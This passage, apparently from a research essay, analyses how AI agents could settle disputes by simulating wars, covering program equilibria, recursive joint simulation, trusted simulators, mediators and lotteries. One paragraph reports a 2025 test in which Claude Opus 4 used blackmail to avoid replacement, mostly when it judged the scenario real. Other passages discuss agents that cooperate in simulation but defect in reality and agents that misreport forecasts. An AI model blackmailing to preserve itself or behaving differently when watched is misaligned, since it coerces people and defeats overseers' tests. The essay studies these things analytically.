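2. Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one, and do whatever it does.

Let ε be 0.05. A's program will probably simulate B's, which will probably simulate A's, and so on, but each program has a 5% chance of cooperating without running a simulation. On average there are 19 simulations before one of the programs does this. The program that was simulating it then cooperates too, and so does every program further up, including the real ones. A rival that always defected would get 5 in the 5% of cases where the FairBot cooperated without simulating it and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2. It would get 3 by cooperating.

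The chance of stopping can be much larger than this. In Oesterheld (2022), *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, exploiting a cooperator gives a payoff of 4 instead of 5, and cooperation is stable for any ε up to 2/3. A larger ε shortens the chain of simulations but gives a defector more chances to exploit the program. With a small ε, the programs simulate each other many times without producing any new information. Filan calls this wasteful, and Oesterheld suggests that a program could detect the pattern, draw the length of the chain at random and work out the result directly. This kind of shortcut would be valuable in a simulated war, where each simulation in the chain might cover a whole campaign.

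The FairBot is also less fragile than a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which would stop cooperating if the rival's code contained an extra space. Oesterheld shows that the FairBot cooperates with several programs that work very differently and cooperate if they can prove that their rival will. Such proofs may be infeasible when the rival is a large neural network, but a FairBot only needs to be able to run the rival.

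The method works less well with more than two players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that a program with two rivals would have to simulate both, and each of those would simulate two more. With ε at 0.05, each program starts 1.9 simulations on average, so the tenth level alone would have about 600. Simulating one rival at random avoids this growth but can hide who is to blame. If A sees B defect, B may only be punishing C for defecting in a simulation that A didn't see.

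Cooper and colleagues get around this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which sets the number of levels of simulation. Each program passes a shortened list to the programs it simulates, so they all stop at the same level. A program can then simulate all its rivals at every earlier level and determine which one defected first. Without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't achieve every outcome that programs comparing source code can.

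DiGiovanni and Clifton use a similar method to implement conditional disclosure. Their program simulates each rival to check whether it will disclose its information and then act as agreed, and normally punishes any rival that won't. Occasionally the program discloses or does its part without waiting for the full result, which ends the regress of programs simulating each other. Doing its part may require everyone's information, because the terms can depend on how strong each side is, so the programs use shared random numbers to stop simulating together.

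If the most anyone can get from the game is 1 and ε is 0.01, DiGiovanni and Clifton's formula limits what a cheat can gain from these early stops to about 0.02. They also keep each program from knowing its level in the chain, because a program that knew could cooperate in simulations and defect in reality.

### Watching the simulation together

The programs described so far each run their own simulations. In Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, the agents watch the same simulation before they act. A shared device works as follows:

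1. With probability 1 − p, the device refuses to simulate, and the agents must act at once.
2. With probability p, it simulates the whole situation, including copies of the agents and of the device. The simulated device follows the same rules, so it may start another simulation inside the first.
3. The agents see what the copies did in every simulation below them, and then act.
4. Only the actions of the real agents earn payoffs.

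The simulations must themselves contain simulations. If the device ran only one, and the copies in it had no device of their own, agents who had watched a simulation would know that they were real. Nobody would respond to what they did next, so in a Prisoner's Dilemma they would defect even if the copies had cooperated. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to playing the game twice when only the second round counts.

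With the full device, an agent that has watched four simulations can't tell whether it is real or is itself a simulation that another pair of agents is watching. The chance that it is real is 1 − p, however many simulations it has seen. Philosophers disagree about how an agent should assign probabilities when it might be one of several copies, but Kovarik and colleagues show that most proposed methods give the same answer here.

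Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have watched a simulation in which someone defected. An agent that has seen only cooperation can expect 3 if it cooperates too. If it defects and is real, it gets 5. But if it is a copy, which has probability p, the agents above it will see the defection and defect too, so the real agents will get 1 each. Defecting is therefore worth 5(1 − p) + p = 5 − 4p on average. Cooperation is stable if this is at most 3, so p must be at least 1/2.

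| Chance of a further simulation (p) | Average number of simulations | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 3 | 3.80 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 3 | 1.80 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 3 | 1.04 |

Game theorists know this calculation from repeated games, where players cooperate now to avoid punishment later. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the two situations are strategically equivalent. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, and reality corresponds to the last. Each round is followed by another with probability p, and only the last round counts. If p is 0.8, the first round is the last with probability 0.2, the second with probability 0.16 and the third with probability 0.128. The rounds would have the same relative weights in an endless game where every round counted, but each mattered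 80% as much as the one before.

Results about repeated games, including the folk theorem, therefore apply here too. If p is high enough, any outcome the players could achieve can be stable, provided it gives each player more than the others could limit that player to. This also applies to games with more than two players.

The agents must not know of a fixed limit on the number of simulations. If they knew that the device could run no more than four, agents who had watched four would know they were real and would defect. Agents who had watched three would then have no reason to cooperate, because nobody watching them would reward it, and the same reasoning applies to agents who had watched two, one or none. Real computers have limits, so the agents would have to be uncertain what the limit was.

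### Unfair outcomes

The theorem allows bad outcomes as well as good ones. Both agents might defect at every level, as they would have without the device. One agent might also extort the other by threatening to defect. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to let its rival exploit it whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

A harsher rule could make B accept exploitation 60% of the time. When p is close to 1, A would then average 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 and B would average 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. B would still do better by complying, since it would get only about 1 if both defected from then on.

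Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to make things better in practice, because each side would have to choose to hand its decision to an agent that the device can simulate, and would do so only if it expected to gain. This is a good reason to think neither side would end up worse off than without the device. But B gets more from the extortionate rule than the 1 it would get by staying out, so voluntary participation doesn't guarantee a fair outcome.

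### Whether an agent could tell

This assumes that the copies can't distinguish a simulation from reality. One objection is that no simulation could be good enough, perhaps because a real agent would know that it was conscious and a simulated one wouldn't be. Kovarik and colleagues reply that an AI agent receives its whole environment as a stream of bits, which a simulation can in principle reproduce. Developers already test simple agents that can't tell testing from use.

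They take the practical objection more seriously. In one example, Alice and Bob are each willing to give to a charity if the other does. They authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Each submits a program that reads a list of earlier donations and returns a number. Cecile runs the recursive simulation on her computer and pays the amounts the top-level programs return. If her computer is secure, the programs cannot detect which level they are running on.

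The task becomes much harder if the programs have to make the payments from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, because Cecile would then need convincing replicas of the banking systems. Kovarik and colleagues expect the difficulty to increase sharply the more an agent interacts with the world. By that standard, war between AI agents is hard to simulate convincingly, because an agent defending a live network could look for hundreds of small signs that the traffic was fake, and finding them might be part of its job.

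### Copies with nothing to lose

If copies of A and B fight a simulated war and know that it is simulated, they can ignore the damage. In the running example, A would win a real war with probability 0.7, and B would lose 0.15 of the prize's value by fighting. If B also had a weapon that raised its chance of winning from 0.30 to 0.45 but did another 0.30 of damage to B, it would not use the weapon in a real war, because doing so would reduce its expected payoff from 0.15 to zero. In a simulation that divides the prize by the odds, B's copy would use the weapon and get 0.45 instead of 0.30. That would leave A with 0.55, less than the 0.60 it could expect from a real war, so A would refuse to sign.

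One remedy is to charge each side for the damage its copy suffers. An outsider should collect the charges, because if they went to the other side, each copy would have a reason to inflict more damage than it would in a real war. The outsider could also return a fixed amount to each side, such as the 0.10 and 0.15 that A and B expect to lose in an ordinary war, so that the charges don't use up what the settlement saves. B would then get 0.30 if its copy left the weapon alone and 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.15 if it didn't, which gives the copy the same reason for restraint that B would have in a real war. But if the simulation names a single winner, B has no share left to charge when its copy loses, so a copy that is about to lose might use the weapon anyway unless B had paid a deposit.

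The other remedy is to keep the copies from knowing that the war is simulated. This is difficult in a settlement, because two sides that have agreed not to fight know that any war between them must be a simulation. The simulator would have to use copies made before the agreement, or remove the copies' memory of it. Even then, a copy might know that agents like it usually settle disputes by simulation. If 99 in 100 of the wars it might be in were simulated, it would have little reason to fear the damage. It would therefore be harder to get realistic behaviour from the copies as simulation replaced war more often.

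Some evidence suggests that current models behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 an invented office job in which it could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. The model used blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in under 7% of those where it wrote that the situation seemed to be a test. The comparison groups runs by what the model wrote, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

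Claude behaved better when it suspected a test, but the worry about a simulated war is that copies would behave worse. The difference could depend on how an agent benefits from impressing observers. A model under evaluation may benefit from seeming harmless, while a copy whose performance determines its side's share has reason to seem willing to do anything to win. Payne's nuclear wargames, in which no model ever made a concession, can't show whether the models would have been as stubborn with something real at stake.

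### When only one side simulates

A might also run its own simulation of B, for instance to decide whether to trust B's promises. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study this in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, using an example in which Alice can let an AI from a company called Bobble invest her $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble each make $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects Bobble to defect, so she keeps her money in the bank.

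Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and find out exactly what it will do. Simulating every time isn't stable, because Bobble would always cooperate, Alice would then save the fee by trusting it blindly, and Bobble would then defect. In the equilibrium where they do business, Bobble defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates five times in six and trusts blindly otherwise. She makes $16,250 on average and Bobble makes $25,000, so both are better off than without simulation.

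Halving the fee would halve how often Bobble defects, but Alice would still simulate five times in six. That rate makes Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and her fee doesn't affect Bobble's payoffs.

Kovařík and colleagues also find games where one-sided simulation does harm. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can help only the side that runs it. If the simulated side will cooperate only while it can keep something private, such as a weak point, simulation may leave both sides worse off.

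These results assume that a simulation reveals the action the other agent will take. But an agent could choose its action using random numbers that the simulator can't predict. In rock-paper-scissors, a simulation would then show only that the opponent plays each move a third of the time, which doesn't help the simulator win.

Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, show how this can destroy trust. In their version, Alice gains 20 if Bob's robot cooperates and loses 100 if it defects, so she will trust any robot that cooperates at least 83.3% of the time. Bob therefore has no reason to send one that cooperates more than about 83.5% of the time. Alice gains too little from trusting that robot to cover the cost of simulating it, so she stops simulating. Bob then has no reason to cooperate, and they do no business.

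Simulation can help again if Alice can trust the robot with less. If Bob's robot became too unreliable, she would switch to a safer arrangement worth less to Bob, so he has a reason to keep it more reliable than the bare minimum. An agent unsure about a rival could likewise start with a small agreement and offer a larger one only if the simulated rival kept its promises often enough.

### Several possible forecasts

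Even a perfect model of both sides may not produce a single forecast. Alice and Bobble's game has a second equilibrium, in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks away without simulating, so someone who knew all the payoffs still couldn't say whether they would do business.

Wars can have the same problem. Imagine that A and B will each hold back their most destructive weapons if they expect the other to do so, and use them otherwise. A limited war and an all-out war are then both equilibria:

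| | Limited war | All-out war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's chance of winning | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| What A and B lose by fighting | 0.10 and 0.15 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Shares for A that both sides prefer to war | 0.60 to 0.85 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

A will say that the war would stay limited, and B will say that it wouldn't. A simulator that forecasts an all-out war might give A a share of 0.50, but A will refuse that if it expects a limited war, which is worth 0.60 to it. Both sides would do better by giving A a share between 0.60 and 0.75 than by fighting either kind of war, so they could settle without deciding which forecast was right. With other numbers, there might be no such share.

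A simulator that calculates equilibria needs a rule for choosing between them. One that runs copies of the agents will get one kind of war or the other in each run, depending on what the copies expect at the start. If 60 runs in 100 stayed limited, the only reason might be that whoever set up the simulation had made most of the copies optimistic. Each side would also have a reason to train its agent to expect the kind of war that gave that side the larger share. Checking that the copy was genuine wouldn't reveal this, because a genuine copy would have the same expectation.

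## Choosing a simulator that both sides can trust

Whoever sets up a simulator makes choices that affect the verdict, such as what kind of war the copies expect. Rivals therefore have to agree on who makes those choices. They could hire an outside AI or institution, build a simulator together, run separate simulators and combine the results, or use one side's simulator after the other side has inspected it.

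| Arrangement | What a side must trust | How a rival could bias the verdict | Available check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside AI or institution | The outsider's honesty and skill | Bribe it or influence its training | Its record in other disputes |
| Jointly built simulator | Its own ability to spot a slanted assumption | Argue for assumptions that flatter its forces | Vary each disputed assumption and see how far the verdict moves |
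| Separate simulators, combined | The rule for combining them | Exaggerate its own simulator's result | Reject results that are too far apart |
| One side's simulator, inspected by the other | The inspector's ability to find hidden flaws | Plant a flaw that only shows up in rare cases | Let the inspector choose the test cases |

One easy test for all four is to swap the two sides' names. If a simulator gave A's forces a 70% chance against B's before the swap, it should still give those forces 70% afterwards. This would expose a simulator that favours A by name, but not one that overrates a type of force that A has more of. In the earlier Lanchester example, red had more units and won under the square law, while green had better units and won under the linear law. Both laws pass the name test, and each side could sincerely argue for the one under which it wins.

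### Models that governments have trusted

Governments have sometimes relied on a shared model in negotiations. In the late 1970s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated the technology and economics of deep-ocean mining for the United Nations talks on the law of the sea. Nyhart, who had led the work, and Samarasan (1987) report in *The Elements of Negotiation Management* that the simulation helped bring consensus. The talks' financial experts had found that they couldn't continue without an agreed set of assumptions, which the model provided.

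Sebenius (1982) argues in *The computer as mediator* that a model that appears independent and credible allows a government to be "convinced" to change its position without conceding anything to its opponent. He adds that models may prove irrelevant where basic values clash.

Nyhart and Samarasan prefer models that the parties build together, because the work exposes unrealistic private assumptions and improves relations between the negotiators. This is their argument, not a research finding. An outsider's model can also succeed. European governments negotiated limits on air pollution with the help of RAINS, a model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. According to IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation*, many participants trusted the model because it was non-partisan and open to every party. IIASA's *Air pollution control for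 healthier environment* adds that negotiators without technical training quickly learned to query the model about the costs and effects of proposals. These are the institute's own accounts, but letting each side run its own queries is a sensible check. A and B could each test their simulator with invented forces, without revealing their real ones.

### Agreeing on a common model

Two honest simulators can disagree even if they use the same data, because their builders may have estimated things differently. Clifton (2021), in *Collaborative game specification*, proposes that agents in this position settle on a common model before they bargain:

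1. Each agent reports its model of the dispute, which it may have distorted.
2. If the two reports are too far apart, the agents refuse to combine them and do what they would have done anyway.
3. Otherwise they average the reports and act on a solution to the combined model, such as the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

In Clifton's example, two agents each choose whether to yield or stand firm, and they clash if neither yields. Each has a slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs and plays its part in the outcome it estimates is best for the two together. A quarter of the time, each concludes that the other should yield, so they clash. If they shared a model, they would pick the same outcome.

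However, each agent would like the common model to favour it. Suppose A honestly estimates its chance of winning at 0.74, B estimates A's chance at 0.66, and A's share will be the average of the two reported estimates, 0.70. A could raise its share to 0.73 by reporting 0.80, but the risk that B will refuse the split discourages this. If refusal means a war worth 0.60 to A, and B would certainly have accepted an honest report, A does worse on average by exaggerating when the chance of refusal exceeds 23%.

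Honest reports will sometimes be too far apart as well, so Clifton concludes that agents using this simple method will sometimes fail to agree on a model. Being able to verify parts of each other's models would help. Clifton chose the cutoff for refusal by trial and error, and the example has only four possible outcomes. A model of a real conflict would be far more complicated, and developers might have to extract it from the behaviour of a trained system.

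A shared model can also be wrong. Clifton gives the example of agents that underestimate how often sensors falsely report a nuclear launch. They might agree to keep their weapons on sensitive triggers because their model makes accidental war look almost impossible.

### Why a peace-loving mediator may not be believed

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, gives a reason to doubt that an outside AI designed to prevent wars would be a good choice of simulator. In his model, one side holds 0.6 of a prize but would win a fight for it with probability only 0.4. Its rival may or may not be willing to fight for more. A mediator gets a hint about whether the rival would fight, which is right 60% of the time, and tells the holder what it has learned.

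A holder that expects its rival to fight will offer more, which makes war less likely. A mediator that only wants peace will therefore warn the holder that the rival will fight, whatever the hint was, so the holder has no reason to believe the warning. With Kydd's illustrative values, if the hint was that the rival probably won't fight and the holder believed the mediator, an honest report would lead to war 20% of the time and a false warning only about 3% of the time.

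To be believed, the mediator must also want the holder to keep a large share. For the same parameter values, it must care about that share at least 0.8 times as much as the holder does. If it cares more than about 1.4 times as much, it will hide real dangers to discourage concessions.

Kydd compares two warnings. In 1982 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina that Britain would fight for the Falklands. He was right, but he sympathised with Britain, and Argentina's leader didn't believe him. In 1999 Serbia accepted NATO's terms after a Russian envoy warned of a ground invasion. Kydd thinks this warning was credible because Russia was on Serbia's side, though others dispute that the threat of invasion mattered.

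A simulator can avoid part of this problem by giving both sides the same binding verdict. If its only goal is peace, it then has no incentive to distort a forecast already inside the bargaining range, since any verdict in that range prevents the war. But the sides still have to decide whether to sign the agreement to use the simulator. Kydd's argument suggests that each side should take advice on this from an AI that shares its interests, because the side has more reason to believe such an adviser when the advice is to accept a disappointing simulator.

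Reputation can also make an outsider more credible. Kydd's *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* finds that a mediator biased toward one side can't build trust between the two, but that wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can overcome limited bias. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, argues that democratic mediators have more to lose by deceiving the parties because their media are more likely to expose it. A simulator with many clients would have a similar reason to be honest, if someone could catch it cheating.

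### Choosing early and combining several models

Rivals will find it easier to agree on a model before they know whom it favours. Investors in catastrophe bonds, who lose money if a specified disaster happens, do something like this. InsurerBrain, an insurance reference site, describes contracts in which the parties agree in advance on the model, its version and the data about insured property. After a disaster, an independent firm runs the model, and the estimated loss determines whether the contract pays out.

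Artemis' *MultiCat Mexico 2012 Class C cat bond notes officially a 50% loss* describes a related contract that depended on a storm's air pressure. After Hurricane Patricia, the firm responsible for the calculation waited for the US National Hurricane Center's final report, then applied the terms. Investors lost half of a $100 million issue.

If A and B chose between Lanchester's laws before knowing which of them would have more units, neither would have a reason to argue for the wrong one. But A could then build whatever forces the chosen model overrates, whereas an insurer can't change a hurricane to suit the model. They could instead agree in advance on a list of acceptable models and draw one at random after both had declared their forces.

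They could also run several models and take the median, the middle result. Suppose five models put A's chance of winning at 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.73 and 0.77. The median and the average are both about 0.70. If A corrupts the model that gave 0.62 so that it outputs 1.00 instead, the average rises to 0.77 but the median only to 0.73. Corrupting any one model can't move the median outside the range from 0.66 to 0.73, but corrupting three could move it anywhere. The median also doesn't protect against a mistake that all five models share, which is likely if their builders used the same data or the same underlying AI model.

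The median of two models' results is their average, so A and B would need a third model from outside. A could then report 1.00 and B could report 0 without harming themselves. The outsider's result would always be the median, giving it as much power as if it were the only simulator. To prevent this, the two sides could combine the median with Clifton's rule and refuse to proceed when their own reports are too far apart.

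### When two chess engines agree

Computer chess has used rivals' own forecasts to end games early. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) runs games between chess programs, called engines, that continually estimate which side is ahead and by how many pawns. Under the rules for earlier seasons, a game was a draw if, at move 35 or later, both engines' estimates had stayed within 0.08 pawns of zero for five moves by each side. Any capture or pawn advance restarted the count. If both estimates had the same side at least 10 pawns ahead for five moves, that side won.

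The draw rule still ends many games, although some spectators complain that it stops games whose outcome is unclear. *Season 28 league 2 statistics* (2025) reports that it ended 48.9% of the games in one stage, about four-fifths of the draws. TCEC dropped the rule for wins in the season starting in November 2020. According to *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20*, engines then played decisive games until checkmate or until six pieces remained, at which point complete tables give the result.

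Even an exact table can give the wrong result if it describes a slightly different contest. In the forum thread *Cursed win at TCEC*, a participant complained of two wrong decisions. The engines played under a rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, but the system that judged the games ignored it.

The engines' estimates are useful because each engine uses its own estimate to choose its moves. If engines reported whatever helped them most, a losing engine would never report being 10 pawns behind, and the rule for wins would never apply. AI agents in a dispute have a reason to misreport. Reading the forecast that an agent actually uses to make its decisions would be safer than asking the agent for one, but it would require much better tools for looking inside the agent.

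### Fighting over one per cent

If a settlement succeeds, the war that would have tested the simulator's forecast never happens. Both sides therefore have to judge the simulator on other cases. If one side built it, the other should choose which past conflicts to test it on, since the builder could have tuned it to fit the well-known ones.

The rivals could also test the simulator by fighting a small war, like the "war in 1% of the universe" in the online proposal. If losses shrink in proportion to the stakes, A and B would together lose 0.0025 of the whole prize, instead of the 0.25 they would lose in a full war.

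The result of one small war is weak evidence of who would win the full one. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, B puts A's chance at 0.4, and an observer thinks both estimates are equally likely to be right. If they fight one small war and A wins, the observer should put 64% on A's estimate. If they fight ten and A wins seven, this rises to 86%. All ten together would still use only a tenth of the resources of the full war.

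This assumes that the small wars resemble the large one. A side that seems weak may do well in a small contest by bluffing, for example by sending only its best units. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is strong. A strong A would win the contest 80% of the time, but a weak A that sent only its best units would win 60% of the time. If A wins, B should raise its estimate only to about 13%. Choosing the units at random would make the test more informative. If a weak A then won only 20% of the time, and a strong A still won 80%, a victory would raise B's estimate to about 31%.

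Small contests can mislead even when both sides compete honestly. A few units may all be able to aim at one another, as the square law assumes, but most units in a large battle can't. In the Lanchester example, red would then win every small test but lose the war to green. Some weapons can't be tested on a small scale. Before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb, it would have been very hard to convince a rival by simulation alone that one would work, especially without teaching the rival how to build it.

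### Who checks the checker

Every check described here needs checking too. A might hire an auditor to inspect the simulator, but B could have bribed the auditor, or anyone who inspects the auditor. With hardware guarantees, the two sides have to trust the manufacturer instead. But as with compliance, they only need enough trust to make signing better than fighting.

In the running example, an honest simulator gives A 0.70, and war is worth 0.60 to it. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B has rigged the simulator to give A nothing. Signing without an audit is then worth 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56, so A would rather fight. Now suppose an auditor would detect rigging 70% of the time, and A could then withdraw and fight. Signing is worth 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.644. If there is also a 10% chance that B has bribed the auditor to stay silent, the value falls to about 0.636, and A should still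 sign. Signing is better than fighting as long as the audit has more than a one-in-three chance of catching a rigged simulator.

A therefore has little reason to add a second auditor in this case. It would need more assurance if it had less to lose by fighting. If war were worth 0.68 to A, for example, the audit would have to catch rigging about 88% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the auditor is no more likely to be bribed when the simulator is rigged. If one company supplied both the simulator and the auditor, B might need to corrupt only that company, and adding more of its auditors would not make A safer.

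## Turning a forecast into a division

Two agents that trust the same simulator still need a rule for turning its forecast into a settlement. Suppose the simulator gives A a 70% chance of winning. The agents could divide the prize in proportion to their chances of winning, giving A 70% and B 30%. They could also hold a lottery that gives the whole prize to A with 70% probability and to B otherwise.

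Either way, A gets 0.70 on average. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare describe p as either the chance of winning everything or the proportion won, and call these interpretations mathematically identical. That is true for an agent with linear utility, which values a share of the prize in proportion to its size. Other agents may strongly prefer one settlement to the other.

### Attitudes to risk

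Suppose each side values a certain share x of the prize at √x, so half the prize is worth about 0.71 to it. The lottery is worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B. A therefore prefers any certain share above 0.7² = 0.49 to the lottery, and B prefers any above 0.3² = 0.09. Any division that gives A between 0.49 and 0.91 is better for both sides than the lottery. Fearon makes the related point that if both sides dislike risk, there are deals they both prefer to war, even when fighting does no damage.

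Now suppose each side values a share of the prize at the square of that share. To give up the lottery, A needs √0.7 of the prize, or about 0.84, and B needs √0.3, or about 0.55. Together they need about 1.4 times the prize, so no certain division satisfies both.

The last column of this table compares certain divisions with war, using the running example's losses of 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B.

| Value of a share x | Shares for A that both prefer to the lottery | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
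| --- | --- | --- |
| √x | 0.49 to 0.91 | 0.36 to 0.98 |
| x | None, but 0.70 is equally good | 0.60 to 0.85 |
| x² | None | None |

Two sides with a mild taste for risk may still both prefer a guaranteed division to a fight. The Florida State University lecture notes *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War* give an example in which one side wins with probability 0.4 and each side loses 0.2 by fighting. With linear utility, the bargaining range covers 0.40 of the prize. It shrinks to about 0.12 if each side values a share x at x^1.5, and disappears if they value it at x^2.

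The lottery still works in that last case. Powell points out that a lottery with the same odds as the war is better for both sides than fighting, whatever their attitude to risk, because it offers the same chances without the damage. Agents that don't know each other's attitudes could therefore make the lottery their default and exchange it for a guaranteed division if both prefer one. With square-root utilities, both would prefer a division of 0.70 and 0.30 to the lottery.

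Fearon compares a leader who likes this kind of risk to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many such leaders have existed. But an agent could prefer the lottery without enjoying gambling. Suppose A and B each need at least 80% of a computing cluster to finish a job before a deadline. If they divide the cluster 70–30, neither finishes, whereas a lottery lets one finish.

### Stakes that are hard to divide

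Fearon lists several ways to divide something that seems indivisible. One side can take it and pay the other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. The sides can also link the dispute to another issue or take turns. Taking turns is sometimes unworkable. In the dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War, alternating kings would have broken too many conventions for anyone to propose it.

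Software agents should find it easier to take turns with a computing cluster. A could have the whole cluster for seven days in every ten, if both agents can pause their work. Taking turns wouldn't help with a secret that loses its value once both sides have it, or with the choice of a single successor system. In those cases the sides need a payment or a lottery.

A lottery can also be better when a compromise takes too much work, even for agents with linear utility. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) gives an example with two agents rearranging blocks. Each agent's goal is worth 26 to it. Achieving both goals would take each agent 24 units of work on average, leaving a gain of 2. Instead, they can do 4 units each on the part they both want, then toss a coin to decide whose goal to complete. The winner does another 10 units and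 gains 12 overall, while the loser loses 4, so each agent's expected gain is 4.

### Wars that end in between

Many wars end without either side taking everything. Suppose a war would leave A with either 0.9 or 0.5 of the prize, with equal probability. A's expected share is 0.7, although A has no chance of total victory. The simulator therefore has to report the probability of each ending, not just the probability of total victory.

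An all-or-nothing lottery can be riskier than a war like this. With square-root utilities, the war is worth about 0.83 − 0.10 = 0.73 to A and 0.51 − 0.15 = 0.36 to B. A lottery that gives A everything with probability 0.7, and B everything otherwise, is worth 0.70 to A and 0.30 to B, so both sides would rather fight.

Powell's argument covers wars with many endings, but only if the lottery gives each ending the same probability as the war would. Here A and B should toss a fair coin to decide whether A gets 0.9 or 0.5. The toss is worth 0.83 to A and 0.51 to B, so both prefer it to war. Giving A 0.70 and B 0.30 for certain is slightly better for both, at about 0.84 and 0.55.

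### Who gets what the war would have destroyed

In the running example, war is worth 0.60 to A and 0.15 to B, so avoiding it saves 0.25 of the prize. The forecast determines the size of this saving, but not how the two sides should divide it. If they divide the prize in proportion to their odds of winning, each side keeps what it would have lost by fighting, so A gains 0.10 and B gains 0.15. If they split the saving evenly, each gains 0.125, which gives A 0.725 and B 0.275.

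The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, chooses the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. Nash showed that it is the only solution that meets five conditions:

- Neither side gets less than it would without a deal.
- No other deal is better for one side without being worse for the other.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they get the same.
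- Changing the units or the zero point in which a side measures its utility makes no difference.
- Removing deals that the sides wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the one they choose.

With linear utility, the product is (x − 0.60)(0.85 − x), which is largest at x = 0.725, so the Nash solution matches the even split. If B values a share at its square root, the Nash solution gives B only about 0.175, because each increase in its share is worth less to B than the last. An even split of the 0.25 would still give B 0.275.

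B would therefore gain by hiding its dislike of risk. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe a similar incentive. In their example, two agents must share a job in which one role takes 2 units of work and the other takes 6. If one agent values its goal at 3 and the other at 6, maximising the product gives the agent that cares less the easy role seven times in eight, so each agent would gain by pretending to care less than it does.

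The even split and the Nash solution also reward threats to do more damage. If A acquired a weapon that did another 0.10 of damage to B without changing who would win, both rules would raise A's share from 0.725 to 0.775. Dividing by the odds would leave it at 0.70, which is a good reason to prefer that simpler rule, at least when the simulator's estimate of the odds is reliable. A would still have an incentive under that rule to become more likely to win.

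### A weighted coin for automated agents

Zlotkin and Rosenschein also proposed a lottery for agents with incompatible goals, such as one that wants a white block on top of a black one and another that wants the reverse. The agents negotiate how to weight a coin, then toss it to decide which one achieves its goal. If they can't agree, everything stays as it is.

Suppose winning is worth 10 to one agent and 1 to the other, after subtracting the work involved. If the first agent wins with probability q, the product of their expected gains is 10q × (1 − q), which is largest when q is one half. The 10 doesn't affect where this maximum falls, so agents that maximise the product choose a fair coin unless the existing state already satisfies one of them, in which case that agent has no reason to accept a coin toss.

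Zlotkin and Rosenschein note that tossing a coin may seem fair but can be inefficient. A fair coin produces an average total gain of 5.5, compared with 10 if the agent with more to gain always wins. If that agent could transfer 5 to the other, both would do at least as well as with the coin, and the total gain would still be 10.

Their coin is an early precedent for settling a conflict between automated agents by lottery, but its weighting doesn't depend on strength, because an agent that refuses the coin gets nothing, however strong it is. If A and B could go to war instead, the same method would give A a 72.5% chance of winning the prize. The difference comes entirely from what each side can expect if they fail to agree.

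### Combining two AIs' goals

The forecast could also determine the goals of a new agent. LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes a story by Scott Alexander in which one superintelligence wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If both know that the first would win a war with probability 0.6, they could replace themselves with a single AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. This AI could use each resource for whichever product it suits better, and outsiders couldn't play one side against the other.

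The designers would have to specify this mix carefully. An AI told to maximise 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks would make only paperclips if both took the same resources to produce. It would make the intended mix if it instead maximised a weighted version of Nash's product, which is the number of paperclips to the power 0.6, multiplied by the number of thumbtacks to the power 0.4.

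### Drawing a random number together

A lottery needs a random number that neither side can control. Clifton and colleagues list the inability to randomise as a possible cause of conflict over indivisible stakes. The cryptographer Manuel Blum showed in 1981 how two people who don't trust each other could toss a coin by telephone. A and B could use the same idea, with the cryptographic commitments that arms inspectors might use:

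1. Each side secretly picks a random whole number from 0 to 99.
2. Each adds a long random string to its number and sends the other a hash of the two together.
3. Once both hashes have arrived, each side reveals its number and string, and the other checks them against the hash.
4. They add the numbers and keep the last two digits. A wins if the result is below 70.

If A picked 58 and B picked 67, the total is 125, so the result is 25 and A wins. As long as B picks its number at random and keeps it secret, every result from 0 to 99 is equally likely, whatever A picks. The same is true if A does this, so each side only has to trust its own random number. Without the hashes, whichever side revealed its number second could choose one that made it win. The long strings prevent a side from hashing all 100 possible numbers to see which one matches.

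A side that refuses to reveal its number has to be treated as the loser, as with any interrupted draw. The sides should also fix the odds before they pick their numbers. Even a fair draw doesn't ensure that the loser will comply with the result.

### One simulated war or many

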